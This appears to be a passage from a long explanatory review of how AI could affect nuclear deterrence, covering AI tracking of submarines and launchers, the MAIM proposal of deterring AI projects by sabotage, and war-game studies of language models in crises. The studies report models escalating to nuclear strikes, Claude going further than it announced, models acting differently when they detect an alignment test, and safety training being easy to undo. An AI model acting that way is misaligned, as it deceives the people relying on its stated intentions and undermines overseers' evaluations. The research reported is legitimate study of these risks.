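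Submarines are harder to find because seawater blocks radar, the ocean is noisy and modern submarines are so quiet that they sometimes collide. AI could combine faint evidence from sonar, magnetic sensors and satellite images of their surface wakes. It could also analyse data from sensors placed in narrow passages, such as the waters between Greenland, Iceland and the United Kingdom. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* mentions a US Navy research programme, Task Force Ocean, that sought to train AI to track submarines better than people can.

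Lieber and Press write that during parts of the Cold War the United States trailed every Soviet missile submarine at sea. Soviet submarines were noisier than American ones and had to pass through narrow waters. Submarines are quieter now, and Russia and China can keep theirs close to home, where they are easier to protect. Winter-Levy cites an analysis in which Tom Stefanick expects missile submarines to remain reliable for at least another 20 years.

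*How Might Artificial Intelligence Affect the Risk of Nuclear War?* (Geist and Lohn, 2018) describes a disagreement at a 2017 RAND workshop over whether AI could track and target a rival's retaliatory forces. A group of mostly nuclear specialists concluded that it could. Another group, which included a prominent AI researcher, disagreed because the rival could deceive the software with false data.

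In the late 1980s an American project, the Survivable Adaptive Planning Experiment, had already tried to use the AI of the time to plan bomber attacks on Soviet mobile missiles. Geist and Lohn looked ahead only to 2040 and mostly left superintelligence aside, reasoning that it would either save or destroy humanity whatever happened to nuclear strategy.

In *Deterrence under uncertainty* (2023), Geist argues that AI could run "fog-of-war machines", systems that coordinate decoys, false signals and fake recordings to confuse an enemy. Lin (2025) reviews the book in *More Data Is Not the Answer* and explains Geist's two reasons for doubting that better sensors will reveal everything.

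Geist's first reason is that some of the data will be false. Analysts need a way to tell which data to ignore, and more data of the same doubtful quality won't give them one. His second reason is that as sensors collect more data, the computation needed to fit it into one consistent picture can grow faster than computing power. If each of 40 objects on a map could be either a launcher or a decoy, there are about 1.1 trillion possible combinations, and each additional object doubles that number.

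Lin points out that this limit applies to the hardest cases, and real battlefields may be easier. Computers can also often find a nearly correct answer quickly. That would be good enough for most battles, but a disarming strike can fail if it misses a handful of launchers. The hiding side knows its own forces and can test its decoys against simulated attacks, while the attacker has to guess what tricks it will face.

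### Command networks and missile defences

Winter-Levy thinks cyberattacks are the most plausible way for AI to help an attacker disable a rival's command systems. A cyberattack might delay a launch order long enough for the attacker's missiles to hit the rival's launchers. But nuclear powers use several separate networks, and some command bunkers are 700 metres underground. An attacker could not test its malware on the real network without risking discovery, and the rival might take the intrusion for the start of a nuclear attack.

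Cutting a government off from its submarines may not stop them from firing. British missile submarines each carry a sealed "letter of last resort" from the prime minister. The captain opens it after concluding that an attack has destroyed the country, and it may contain an order to retaliate.

Missile defences have less than 30 minutes to stop warheads that travel at about 20 times the speed of sound. AI could help tell warheads from decoys, but a nuclear-armed rival can vary its decoys and stage misleading tests. According to Winter-Levy, the United States has discussed spending about $3.5 trillion over 20 years on a system that might stop North Korea's missiles but not Russia's. The rival could also send a nuclear weapon by uncrewed torpedo or smuggle one into the country.

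### Whether AI could win on the battlefield instead

A leading state might not need to disarm its rival if it could win conventional wars easily. In the RAND report that recommends using AI for mass and deception, Heitzenrater, Frelinger and colleagues (2026) divide warfare into four competitions: quantity against quality, hiding against finding, centralised against dispersed command, and cyber offence against cyber defence.

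The Lanchester square law, a simple model of attrition that weighs quality against quantity, calculates a force's strength by multiplying the quality of each weapon by the square of the number of weapons. ScienceBlog's *The Next War Will Be Won by Whoever Has the Most Expendable Robots* describes an example in which 300 advanced autonomous jets fight 950 cheaper drones, and each jet is nine times as effective as a drone. The jets have a strength of 9 × 300², or 810,000, and the drones have 950², or 902,500. In this model, the drones win with about 300 left.

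The report estimates that China's crewed J-20 costs 4.7 times as much as a robotic fighter would. At that ratio, 950 drones would cost about as much as 200 of the better jets. A country with weaker AI but more factories could therefore match its rival. But the law assumes that all the aircraft can fire at each other, so it overstates the value of numbers if the better jets can shoot from beyond the drones' range.

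On hiding and finding, the report takes the same view as Geist's book, that AI may add to the fog of war. Geist is one of the report's seven authors, so it is not independent support for his book.

The report also predicts that armies will keep mixing central and local command. Even a brilliant AI system at headquarters would lack information that units at the front have, and the enemy could cut its communications with them. Senior commanders would therefore set the goals and let local units decide how to reach them.

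In cyber conflict, an attacker now needs to find only one flaw in the millions of lines of code that a defender has to protect. In the long run, AI could help defenders more than attackers by writing software with fewer flaws, although the AI tools would become targets too. A country that was slow to replace its old software might still face a dangerous period in which a rival could find flaws faster than the country could repair them.

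Weisiger (2025) argues more generally in *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence* that even a perfect intelligence could not win easily, because armies learn to be unpredictable. If a defender tosses a coin to decide which of two mountain passes to guard, even the cleverest attacker will run into the defending force half the time. Germany's defeat of France in 1940 depended on luck as well as deception, because a quicker French and British response could have cut off the attacking army. An AGI might have found the best plan available to Germany, but that plan would still have depended partly on luck.

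Weisiger expects AGI to give its largest advantage in cyberspace but says it would have no reliable way to cross an "air gap", the physical separation of a computer from other networks. Air gaps make attacks harder but don't always prevent them. The Stuxnet program damaged uranium centrifuges at an isolated Iranian site, probably after someone carried it in on a portable drive.

He adds that military power does not always bring political control, as the United States found in Afghanistan and Iraq. This argument does little to reassure a government that fears destruction more than occupation.

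### An advantage short of disarming

Experts disagree about whether a strike that destroyed most of a rival's nuclear arsenal would be useful. Many academics think that destroying 90 per cent of Russia's or China's weapons would make little difference, because the rest could still devastate the United States. The United States has long pursued "damage limitation", on the view that losing two cities is very different from losing 20.

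Fearon compares a nuclear crisis to an auction in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of war. Suppose a state would lose 10 by backing down and 1,000 in a nuclear war. It would stand firm if the risk of war were below about 1 per cent. If AI reduced its losses in a nuclear war to 200, it would accept a risk of up to about 5 per cent and could outbid a rival that still faced the original losses.

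A rival fighting for survival would still risk much more, so this advantage would matter mainly in disputes over allies or territory. Geist and Lohn think AI could undermine stability just by casting doubt on retaliation at some level of conflict. They quote Denis Healey, a former British defence minister, who said that a 5 per cent chance of American retaliation was enough to deter the Russians, but reassuring the Europeans took 95 per cent. A lead in AI might therefore change the outcome of a crisis over Taiwan without giving the leading country control over the other.

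### How AI could still break deterrence

Pimpale argues that a disarming strike has been too expensive rather than impossible. If a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor that stops it costs $10 million, the defence loses. He thinks AI could cut the cost of developing and making military equipment by a factor of ten by the mid-2030s, while a rival without such AI would still pay the old price.

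The leading state could then afford large numbers of radar satellites to find launchers and submarine wakes, underwater drones to follow submarines, and tens of thousands of interceptors in space. Satellites could use pulses of light to detect submarines up to 200 metres below the surface, though only in clear weather. More accurate missiles could carry smaller warheads, which might reduce deaths from a first strike from millions to tens of thousands and make leaders more willing to order one.

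Pimpale's figures leave the size of these savings uncertain. At two American rocket companies he examines, materials, manufacturing and launches account for 31 to 51 per cent of spending. If AI made everything else free, total costs would fall by a factor of only two or three. He argues that the savings could be larger because research and testing also make up much of the price of components. Some instruments that help satellites orient themselves sell for more than $100,000 but contain parts worth a few thousand.

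A tenfold saving would also only cut the price of his interceptor from $10 million to $1 million, the same as the missile. In the case where he shows the defence winning, the interceptor costs $100,000, which would require a hundredfold saving. Decoys would give the missile a further advantage. But the leader would not need an interceptor cheaper than the missile if it were also much richer than its rival, and AI might make it so.

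A superintelligent system might also find a method that none of these calculations includes. Winter-Levy and Lalwani accept that AI could find submarines in ways people cannot foresee, and that a very rapid advance could change their conclusion. Geist's argument about computation applies to any computer, but a submarine could still be found if it gave off a signal its owner did not know about.

Winter-Levy thinks the danger depends on whether AI gives one state new military abilities faster than its rival can adapt. A rival would notice a network of underwater sensors under construction, but it might not notice if the leader suddenly became much better at interpreting data it already had. Even if the rival didn't notice, the leader's armed forces would need time to plan and prepare an attack, and its president would have to risk nuclear war on an untested claim. These obstacles make an immediate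 strike unlikely, but they are less reassuring if the advantage lasts for years.

### The effects of believing that deterrence is failing

A false belief that AI has made a state's nuclear forces vulnerable can also cause a crisis. A government that expects only one warhead out of 100 to survive an attack has a strong reason to fire on warning. Geist and Lohn write that a tracking system needs only to seem capable to be destabilising. They suggest that a nearly effective system might be more dangerous than one that already works, perhaps because the rival still has time to act.

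Russia has already responded to fears of this kind. Geist and Lohn attribute its work on the nuclear torpedo now called Poseidon to worries about American targeting and missile defences. Russia also returned to large missiles in silos after its leaders became less sure that mobile missiles could survive. These silos are vulnerable to a first strike, so this increased the pressure to launch during an attack rather than after it.

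Other protective measures carry similar risks. Winter-Levy notes that launchers have more accidents if they drive faster, and that giving junior officers authority to fire makes unauthorised or mistaken use more likely. Pimpale expects that before the state leading in AI has finished any of its new systems, frightened governments will build more warheads and shorten the time for decisions. They might also try to sabotage the leading state's AI.

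The evidence so far suggests that a lead in AI would not be decisive against Russia or China. An attacker would need near-perfect success in several difficult tasks at once, and its rival could respond to each. As long as that is true, Fearon's calculations about the losses from war still apply, and a preventive attack would be very hard to justify. But only governments that trust their own forces will find those calculations reassuring. Weisiger likewise expects military AI to be destabilising only if leaders believe exaggerated claims about its immediate effects, which some may.

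### Evidence that would settle the question

The most direct evidence would come from exercises. A navy could use its best AI to try to track its own missile submarines for several months, with the crews free to use decoys and change their habits. An army could do the same with mobile launchers. Even finding 90 per cent of them would not make a disarming strike possible. But finding 99.9 per cent, repeatedly and against crews that had learned from earlier exercises, would be strong evidence that deterrence was in danger.

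Interceptors would need a similar test against dozens of warheads at once, along with decoys new to the software. Comparing the price of an interceptor with that of an additional missile would show whether Pimpale's argument was becoming more realistic. Outsiders could also count satellites and underwater drones. The United States plans to launch the first satellite of a new radar constellation in 2028, so evidence about its ability to follow mobile launchers may come before the mid-2030s.

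Governments would keep most exercise results secret, but outsiders might learn something from their behaviour. If a navy learned that its submarines were easy to follow, it might keep them closer to home or ask for more weapons of other kinds. Unfounded fear could cause the same changes, so they would be better evidence of what a government believed than of what an attacker could do.

Cyberattacks on command networks would be the hardest to judge. A state that had found a way into its rival's network would have good reason to keep it secret, because the rival could fix the vulnerability as soon as it knew.

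## Would threats of sabotage keep the peace?

A government that fears a rival's AI could sabotage it without going to war, for example by corrupting the rival's software or cutting the power to its data centres. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, published in March 2025, Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue that the threat of sabotage could stop any country from racing to superintelligence. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation; Schmidt used to run Google; and Wang then headed Scale AI, which supplies training data. They call the arrangement mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, the nuclear standoff in which neither side can attack without being destroyed in return.

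### The proposal

Fear of domination leads other writers to expect preventive war. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang start from the same fear, and from the danger that a country could lose control of its own superintelligence. They expect a great power to disable a rival's project before the rival could dominate others or lose control. A country that foresaw this would have little reason to start a project.

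Spies would watch the project first, and attacks would then escalate. According to MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025), they would begin with covert sabotage, followed by open cyberattacks, physical strikes and finally attacks on targets unrelated to AI. Starting with small attacks gives the rival a chance to back down and lets the attacker find out whether small attacks are enough.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think this standoff will arise without any agreement, but that governments need to make it safer. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to critics, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) suggest that governments explain which projects they would attack and how they would escalate, keep discussing these limits, and let each other see what they are building. They also advise against protecting projects so heavily that a rival would see it as a drastic escalation. The original paper recommends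 building data centres in rural areas, where an attack would kill fewer people.

### A prediction and a policy

MAIM is both a prediction that states will behave this way and a recommendation that they plan on it. Oscar Delaney of IAPS, an AI policy think tank, has estimated how likely the prediction is to come true if the United States leads and China is the saboteur. He sees about a 70 per cent chance that China will expect an American superintelligence to leave it almost powerless. If it does, he sees a 60 per cent chance that Chinese attacks will delay American AI by at least six months, and if they do, a 60 per cent chance that the United States will back down rather than risk a world war. Multiplying the three gives about 25 per cent.

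The same figures imply a 17 per cent chance (0.7 × 0.6 × 0.4) that China's attacks cause a serious delay and the United States does not back down, which is the case where war would be most likely. These are one researcher's guesses, but they show that someone can believe in the motive for sabotage and still doubt that sabotage would keep the peace.

There is little evidence so far that states are behaving as predicted. MIRI asked in 2025 why states were not already threatening or sabotaging each other's AI projects. By December 2026 neither the United States nor China had used force over AI, although successful covert sabotage might have stayed secret. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Michael Mazarr of RAND writes that, according to most reports, Chinese experts see the competition as gradual, with no moment of profound disadvantage approaching.

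A country's decision on whether to adopt MAIM as a policy affects how it should build its data centres. Delaney notes that people who favour MAIM might put data centres in remote places and stop short of the strongest cybersecurity. People who want the United States to race would do the opposite and threaten severe retaliation for any attack. A government that left its projects exposed would be taking a serious risk if its rival had not accepted the same rules.

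### What the threat needs

Deterrence by threat of sabotage has four requirements. Both sides must recognise a red line that a project must not cross. The state making the threat must detect a violation in time to act. Its attack must do enough damage to make the project not worth the risk. The victim must also limit its response, because a government that expected nuclear retaliation would probably not attack.

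*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) argues that stability would require each country to be able to see enough of the other's AI work and to have enough capacity to sabotage it. If only one country had these abilities, it could hold its rival back while racing ahead itself.

### Observing a rival's progress

*Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), published in AI Frontiers, which Hendrycks edits, argues that states will struggle to detect violations. Governments can count chips and data centres, but progress also depends on better algorithms, new model designs and ways to learn more from the same data. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that cost considerably less to develop than leading American ones. Senior officials from the Biden and Trump administrations said it surprised them.

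Intelligence agencies would also have to watch many laboratories at once, including at least a dozen in the United States. Chinese laboratories are probably harder to infiltrate, and either government could spread false information to make its projects look less advanced. Spying could itself raise tensions, because an agent who copies files to gauge a project's progress can also use them to help a competing project.

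Hendrycks and Khoja reply that poor visibility into AI projects is a danger in any race to superintelligence, whether or not governments adopt MAIM. They add that security at most laboratories is lax enough for foreign intelligence services to get in. They are right that abandoning MAIM would not make AI projects easier to observe. But a policy of attacking on the basis of intelligence makes errors in that intelligence more dangerous.

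Proponents also hope that states can use the threat of sabotage to demand inspections. MIRI calls this circular, because a state needs the inspections to know when to carry out its threat. The state could threaten other targets until its rival opened its laboratories, but that would be blackmail, which states have good reason to resist.

### One large training run

Suppose state B sees that state A has filled an enormous data centre with chips. B's spies report that A is using it for the largest training run yet. A might be making a better chatbot, or a system that could take over its AI research. B believes that one such run in 20 is dangerous. Its analysts have a test, based on signs such as A's recruitment and electricity use, that raises an alarm for 80 per cent of dangerous runs and 10 per cent of harmless ones. They could also run a second, independent test that is equally accurate.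 Across 1,000 such runs, the results would be:

| | Dangerous | Harmless |
|---|---|---|
| All runs | 50 | 950 |
| First test raises an alarm | 40 | 95 |
| Both tests raise an alarm | 32 | about 10 |

After one alarm, the chance that the run is dangerous is only about 30 per cent (40 out of 135), because harmless runs are much more common.

Suppose B would lose 100 by failing to stop a dangerous project, and 20 on average through retaliation for any attack. Suppose also that the chance a project is dangerous is about 30 per cent. If sabotage works half the time, attacking is worthwhile only when the chance of danger is above 40 per cent, so B waits. If sabotage works 80 per cent of the time, the threshold falls to 25 per cent and B attacks, even though about seven in ten of its attacks would hit harmless projects. Better sabotage makes the threat more credible, but it also makes B more willing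 to act on weak evidence.

A false alarm could lead B to wreck an ordinary commercial service. A would know it had done nothing wrong, might conclude that B was using safety as an excuse to hold it back, and could retaliate. AI Frontiers gives the hypothetical example of the United States mistaking a Chinese stockpile of chips for a bid for superintelligence when China was preparing a nationwide cloud service.

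A missed warning could do at least as much harm. In the example, ten dangerous runs in 1,000 raise no alarm, so B does nothing while A gains a decisive advantage or loses control of its system. B might see the data centre clearly but miss a new model design that made A's system far more powerful.

Waiting for the second test before attacking would cut attacks on harmless projects from 95 to about ten. B would then be about 77 per cent sure that a project it attacked was dangerous. But waiting would let 18 dangerous runs through instead of ten, and the second test takes time.

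### When AI does the research

How much time B has depends partly on whether people or AI systems do A's research. When people do most of it, a rival six months behind can expect the gap to be about the same three months later. Hendrycks and Khoja worry about an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems carry out AI research without people. If this made A's research ten times as fast, then in three months A would do 30 months of work at the old pace while B did three months' worth, and A's lead would grow from six months to 33.

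A state could begin automating AI research on chips it already had, so satellite images might show no change. MIRI notes that some people think AI could then improve itself too fast for a rival to notice and respond. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most projections put the time from the start of this self-improvement to superintelligence at months to years, which they consider plenty of time for sabotage.

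That answer is more convincing if A needs years to reach superintelligence than if it needs only a few months. Suppose B needs two months to notice the automated research and run its first test, two more months to run the second test and one month to prepare an attack. If A needs a year to reach superintelligence, B can run both tests, prepare an attack and have seven months left. If A needs four months, B has to attack after an alarm from the first test alone, when it is only 30 per cent sure, or not attack at all.

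A can make the same calculation. If it expects B to attack on weak evidence, it may strike B first. AI Frontiers warns that each side could then try to act first, even if neither project was close to superintelligence.

### Vague red lines

Hendrycks has suggested thousands of AI systems doing fully automated AI research as an example of a red line. MIRI objects that this line leaves almost no margin for error, because a project that reached it could be close to a decisive advantage. A laboratory could also reach the line through steps that each seem too small to justify an attack, which is known as salami slicing. For example, AI might do 60 per cent of the laboratory's research one year and 70 per cent the next.

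Dangerous AI is also hard to separate from useful AI. A model trained to write ordinary software will probably be better at AI research too, and its developers may not know how much better until they test it. They can then improve it further by giving it new tools. A rule strict enough to prevent automated research might therefore also prevent much ordinary development.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that deterrence does not require exact red lines. American generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response. They have not said how destructive it would have to be, yet no cyberattack has taken down the American power grid. Governments could also clarify their limits through talks, and small early attacks could show a rival that it had gone too far.

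The power grid example shows that a threat can work without an exact threshold. But everyone would notice a national blackout, whereas outsiders might not notice when a laboratory stopped relying on its human researchers. MIRI prefers an earlier red line, such as making advanced chips or concentrating computing power in large data centres. These activities are easier to see, but restricting them would delay some of AI's benefits. Hendrycks and Khoja accept that earlier limits might be needed and think their transparency measures could support such limits.

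### Sabotage that may only delay

Developers watch their training runs closely and save copies of the model as they go, so they can often undo sabotage by returning to an earlier copy. Attacks on hardware may also have limited reach. According to MIRI, even Stuxnet probably hit only 11 per cent of the Iranian centrifuges it could have affected. A data centre's operators might stop similar malware by switching off the power.

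In tabletop exercises described by MIRI, players representing the United States and China often sabotaged each other's AI projects. This slowed both projects, but MIRI had not yet seen sabotage stop AI development. The sample is small, and such results depend heavily on how much damage the organisers assume sabotage would do.

A delay can still matter if it affects one side more than the other. If China set American AI back six months and suffered no damage itself, it could erase a six-month lead. But if both countries lost a third of their progress, the United States would stay ahead.

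Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, point to a deeper problem with threatening only the project. A state that gives in loses its programme, and one that refuses may lose it to sabotage. If it loses about the same either way, it may as well refuse, since the sabotage might fail.

Hendrycks and Khoja answer that MAIM can be useful even if it does not stop a determined state. The state would have to spend money on protecting its project instead of on research. It might choose safer methods if its rival threatened only the riskiest ones. If it ignored every warning, the rival would have better evidence of its intentions. Delaney adds that an attacker could make a model's owner afraid to use it for military purposes by planting hidden flaws in it, or just by claiming to have done so.

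These effects could slow a race, but may not prevent one, and could make winning less useful. MIRI concludes that an effective threat would probably have to include targets other than the AI project. That would change MAIM from deterrence by denial, which makes a project likely to fail, into deterrence by punishment, which threatens harm that would outweigh the benefits of even a successful project. Denial is usually considered less likely to cause escalation.

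### Sabotage that may escalate

Sabotage could provoke a much larger response. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, Wildeford and Delaney point out that the 2018 US nuclear posture review left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. China's leaders might prefer the risk of American domination to the risk of nuclear war. If the United States expected them to think that way, it could ignore their threats of sabotage.

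Rehman and colleagues call threats to sabotage AI development "unilateral and coercive". They also warn of a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror", in which each side searches the other's research for signs of danger and is likely to misread them. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the state seeking total dominance is the coercive one, while its rival is defending itself. They expect more governments to accept this as they come to understand superintelligence, and note that mutual assured destruction would have sounded absurd in 1930.

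An escalation ladder helps only if the victim understands the first small attack as a warning. The victim might instead suspect that a larger attack is coming, especially if it finds foreign code in its power grid as well as its data centres. If it cannot tell who was responsible, it might retaliate against the wrong country.

Better cybersecurity could make the remaining threats more dangerous. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that deterrence would depend on threats of missile strikes if AI projects became very resistant to cyberattack and other sabotage. Hendrycks and Khoja therefore want projects to remain somewhat vulnerable. But *Superintelligence Strategy* also aims to keep dangerous AI away from terrorists, and a laboratory that foreign agents can enter is also easier for other intruders to enter.

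### The comparison with nuclear deterrence

Wildeford and Delaney list seven conditions that helped prevent nuclear war and find that MAIM does not clearly meet any of them. A nuclear launch, for example, is obvious, and the victim can usually tell who fired. Mazarr argues that MAIM reverses the logic of the Cold War, when peace depended on neither side being able to gain from a first strike. Under MAIM, both sides would make the threat of a first strike their official policy.

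Hendrycks and Khoja call the nuclear comparison a teaching aid. They say MAIM is closer to American efforts to stop Iran from developing nuclear weapons. MAIM doesn't require retaliation or proof of who carried out an attack, because the likelihood of sabotage is enough to discourage a project. They also hope it will be needed for only some years, until states can agree on something more stable.

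This reply answers some of the seven points, but it does not restore what made nuclear deterrence fairly stable. A state with a secure nuclear force can safely wait during a crisis, but under MAIM a state that waits may find that its rival has protected its project or become too powerful to challenge. The comparison with Iran is not very reassuring either, because Iran had no nuclear weapons to answer American attacks with and still hit back at Gulf states.

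### Resilience instead of threats

Mazarr's alternative to MAIM is a "Resilient Equilibrium". The United States and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects and would cooperate against shared dangers, such as terrorists using AI to make biological weapons. Each would gather as much intelligence as it could about the other's progress and keep investing to avoid falling far behind. Most importantly, each would hide, disperse and defend its AI infrastructure and prepare its society to withstand attacks and accidents. Frelinger and Mueller also want to make the AI industry harder to disrupt.

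The plan depends on Mazarr's expectation that superintelligence will arrive in many small steps and at different times in different fields. He thinks misuse and accidents are more likely than a sudden bid for world domination. If he is right, a country could keep up without attacking anyone, and better defences would make attacks less tempting.

But if progress came in a sudden leap, the promises not to attack would face a commitment problem, and the hidden data centres would make a rival's intentions harder to judge. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that a secretive, heavily protected race would cause panic. Mazarr admits that promises alone would not be enough and that leaders who expected a sudden shift might still attack.

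MAIM also works better when progress is slow, because a state has more time to check its evidence and can begin with small attacks. After a sudden leap, it would have to rely on uncertain intelligence and perhaps on missiles. Threats of sabotage could therefore help slow a race that both sides can observe, but they are a poor safeguard against fast, secret projects, which would frighten rivals most.

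## What experiments and war games show about escalation

Many arguments about AI and war depend on how leaders, officers and machines would behave in crises that have never happened. In the report on its 2023 crisis games, CSIS complained that nobody had properly tested the claim that AI makes crises less stable. People who made the claim relied on literature reviews, imagined scenarios and war games meant to give players a new perspective. Researchers have since run many more experiments. Most test language models, the systems behind chatbots, because a model can play through hundreds of crises without anyone gathering officials to take part.

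### Simulated nations and human experts

*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) reports simulations in which language models ran countries without human oversight. In each simulation, eight copies of the same model each led an invented nation for 14 simulated days. Each day a copy could send messages and take up to three other actions from a list of 27, which ranged from trade talks to nuclear attack. The researchers ran each of five models ten times in each of three scenarios, which began with no conflict, an invasion or a cyberattack.

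The models tended to build up their armed forces even without an initial conflict, and some became much more aggressive from one day to the next. Nuclear attacks were rare. In the scenario without an initial conflict, they made up about 0.2 per cent of the actions of GPT-3.5 and Llama 2, while GPT-4 and Claude 2 launched none.

Rivera and colleagues scored each action, from −2 for de-escalation to 60 for a nuclear attack, and added up the scores. These totals can mislead because a model that takes more actions scores higher. In one scenario, GPT-4 averaged 9.8 without taking any violent action, while Llama 2 averaged 4.4 even though it sometimes used nuclear weapons.

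GPT-4's final training, in following instructions and avoiding harm, made a large difference. Rivera and colleagues also tested a version without it, and about 7 per cent of that version's actions were nuclear attacks. Companies do not normally offer such a model to the public, but the researchers warn that users can undo safety training fairly easily.

The invented nations in the study by Rivera and colleagues had conflicting goals from the start, so even the peaceful scenario was not neutral. The study also had no human players for comparison. The researchers suggest that models may escalate because scholars have written more about how crises grow than about how they calm down, but they did not test this.

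*Human vs. Machine* (2024), by Max Lamparth and colleagues, compared how 214 national security experts and several language models responded to a fictional crisis between the United States and China in which neither side could use nuclear weapons. The models could be more aggressive than the experts. Changes in the scenario significantly affected the models' choices, but telling a model that its players were pacifists or aggressive sociopaths did not. A real government's decisions depend partly on who makes them, so these models would be a poor guide to what a particular government would do.

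### Nuclear crises between newer models

Newer models used nuclear weapons much more readily in simulations by Kenneth Payne of King's College London. His paper *AI Arms and Influence* (2026) tested whether models could predict their opponents, judge their own abilities and behave as theories of war expect. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played 21 games as leaders of two nuclear powers that resembled the United States and the Soviet Union. Each turn, both sides simultaneously chose one of 30 options, ranging from surrender to all-out nuclear war. They also declared an intention, which they did not have to honour.

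Payne reports that 95 per cent of the games involved tactical nuclear use. He counts any game that reached the option of a limited nuclear strike or one ranked above it. Two of the higher options are only threats, so the share of games with an actual strike may be lower. No model chose any of the eight options that made a concession, and opponents backed down after only a quarter of nuclear moves.

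The models often failed to predict each other's actions. Claude did what it had announced 84 per cent of the time at low levels of conflict, but at higher levels it went further than it had announced in 60 to 70 per cent of cases. Its opponents did not learn to predict this. In one game, GPT-5.2 held back for 18 turns and then launched several nuclear strikes on the nineteenth, when Gemini had predicted a conventional attack.

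GPT-5.2 was much more aggressive in games with a deadline. Payne ranked the options from −95 to 1,000. In games without a deadline, the median of its highest moves was 175, which means deploying tactical nuclear weapons near the front, and it lost all four games against other models. In games with a deadline, the median was 900, which falls between a threat to destroy cities and a final warning, and it won six out of eight. If deadlines had made no difference, there would have been only about a 3 per cent chance of all six wins coming in games with a deadline.

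But the deadline may not explain the change, because Payne did not run the same scenario with and without one. Some of the scenarios with deadlines also had more frightening briefings. One briefing said that the side that struck first would probably survive and that success required "decisive nuclear action". Another said that defeat would destroy the regime and that the leader had to consider all options. A third scenario with a deadline, about mineral deposits, had no such warning, yet GPT-5.2 used nuclear weapons in both of its games. This is some evidence that the deadline mattered, but that scenario also gave the entire prize to whoever held more territory at the end, which may also have encouraged escalation.

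The rules also rewarded escalation. The side that chose the more escalatory option gained territory, and a side with enough territory won the game. Nuclear strikes destroyed armed forces, but a leader earned nothing for keeping people alive or settling the dispute. All-out war counted as mutual destruction only if both sides chose it on the same turn. Conceding was usually a bad move in this game, so the models' failure to concede is weak evidence of how they would advise a government.

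The simulation imitated accidents by sometimes replacing a side's nuclear move with a more extreme one and telling only that side. This happened in 86 per cent of the games. GPT-5.2 reached all-out nuclear war twice. Payne attributes the last step to an accident both times, though some of his footnotes describe it as the model's choice. Gemini deliberately chose all-out war once.

In every game that paired a rising power with a declining one, Payne found that a model produced arguments for acting before the balance of power shifted. These arguments resemble the preventive motive in Fearon's work, but the briefings encouraged them and the models' training data probably included the theory. They do not show that human leaders would reason the same way.

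### The same model under different rules

Models chose nuclear strikes much less often in a test without territory to win. In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) tested how much a model's advice depends on the question and the country it is advising. International relations experts wrote 151 scenarios about crises, arms control and the spread of nuclear weapons, and eight models gave about 380,000 answers. In the crisis scenarios, each model chose between no escalation, conventional threats or force, and nuclear threats or force. All eight recommended nuclear use in under 2 per cent of their answers but nuclear threats in 8 to 22 per cent.

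In a third study, *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, Touchent (2026) asked nine models to advise a nuclear-armed country in a game against one without nuclear weapons. A nuclear strike won the game immediately, and the other side could not retaliate. The prompt did not mention deaths or ethics. Four of the nine models launched in at least 83 per cent of runs in every scenario, including those where their side was already winning comfortably.

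GPT-5.2 took part in all three studies:

| Study | Result of a nuclear strike | How often GPT-5.2 chose one |
|---|---|---|
| Jensen and colleagues | No stated reward | Under 2% of answers |
| Payne, no deadline | Territory, with a risk of retaliation | 17% of games |
| Payne, deadline | Territory, with a risk of retaliation | Every game |
| Touchent, in English | Certain victory, no retaliation | Every run |

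The rates are not directly comparable because the studies count different things and Payne's figures may include threats. But the differences are so large that the rules probably matter more than any fixed tendency in the model.

It is hard to tell from these simulations whether newer models escalate more. In Rivera and colleagues' simulations, GPT-4 was less violent than the older GPT-3.5. Payne's models used nuclear weapons far more than GPT-4 had, but under rules that rewarded them for it. A fair comparison would require putting old and new models through the same crisis.

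The options offered to models also affect their answers. Jensen and colleagues repeated some of their questions with "None of the above" as an extra option. Models chose it in 12 of 64 answers about crises and in 14 of 24 about arms control, and all 14 of the arms control answers proposed cooperation with conditions. In the main test, where models could only accept or refuse, two of them had refused to cooperate on arms control about 70 per cent of the time. Some of that apparent hostility may therefore come from the lack of a middle option.

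Models also gave inconsistent answers. When Jensen and colleagues asked the same crisis question five times, a model gave the same answer every time for only 43 per cent of the questions. For 24 per cent, its answers included both nuclear and non-nuclear options. An official who disliked the first answer could ask again and might get a different one.

The models' recommendations also varied with the country they were advising. On average, they recommended nuclear threats or strikes in 31 per cent of answers when advising North Korea and in 10 per cent when advising the United States. Some of this difference may reflect real differences in policy. But an analyst who used such a model to predict North Korea's behaviour could get an alarming forecast whether or not it was justified.

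### Wording, language and being tested

In Touchent's game, the language a model reasoned in could change its decision. When its side was already winning, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 40 per cent of runs in English and in none in Japanese. In a follow-up test, Touchent kept the prompt in English but told the model which language to reason in. It launched in 93 per cent of runs when reasoning in English and 37 per cent when reasoning in Japanese. Adding an instruction to do all its analysis in English therefore more than doubled the model's launch rate from the original 40 per cent.

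Most of the models that launched almost every time did so in all four languages that Touchent tried. Changing the wording also had a limited effect in Jensen and colleagues' study, where adding sentences about a threat to the country's survival and a possible strategic nuclear strike significantly increased nuclear recommendations from three of the eight models, by 4 to 8 percentage points.

Touchent presented the decision whether to use nuclear weapons as a move in a board game because several models refused to answer when asked about it directly. A model that launches a nuclear attack in the game may therefore refuse to recommend one as an adviser.

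Models also behave differently when the prompt indicates that someone is testing their values. In *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*, Chupilkin (2026) asked 20 models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, to imagine leading a country and rate their willingness to start a full-scale war from 0 to 100. He varied the chance of success, public support, civilian and military deaths, and economic cost.

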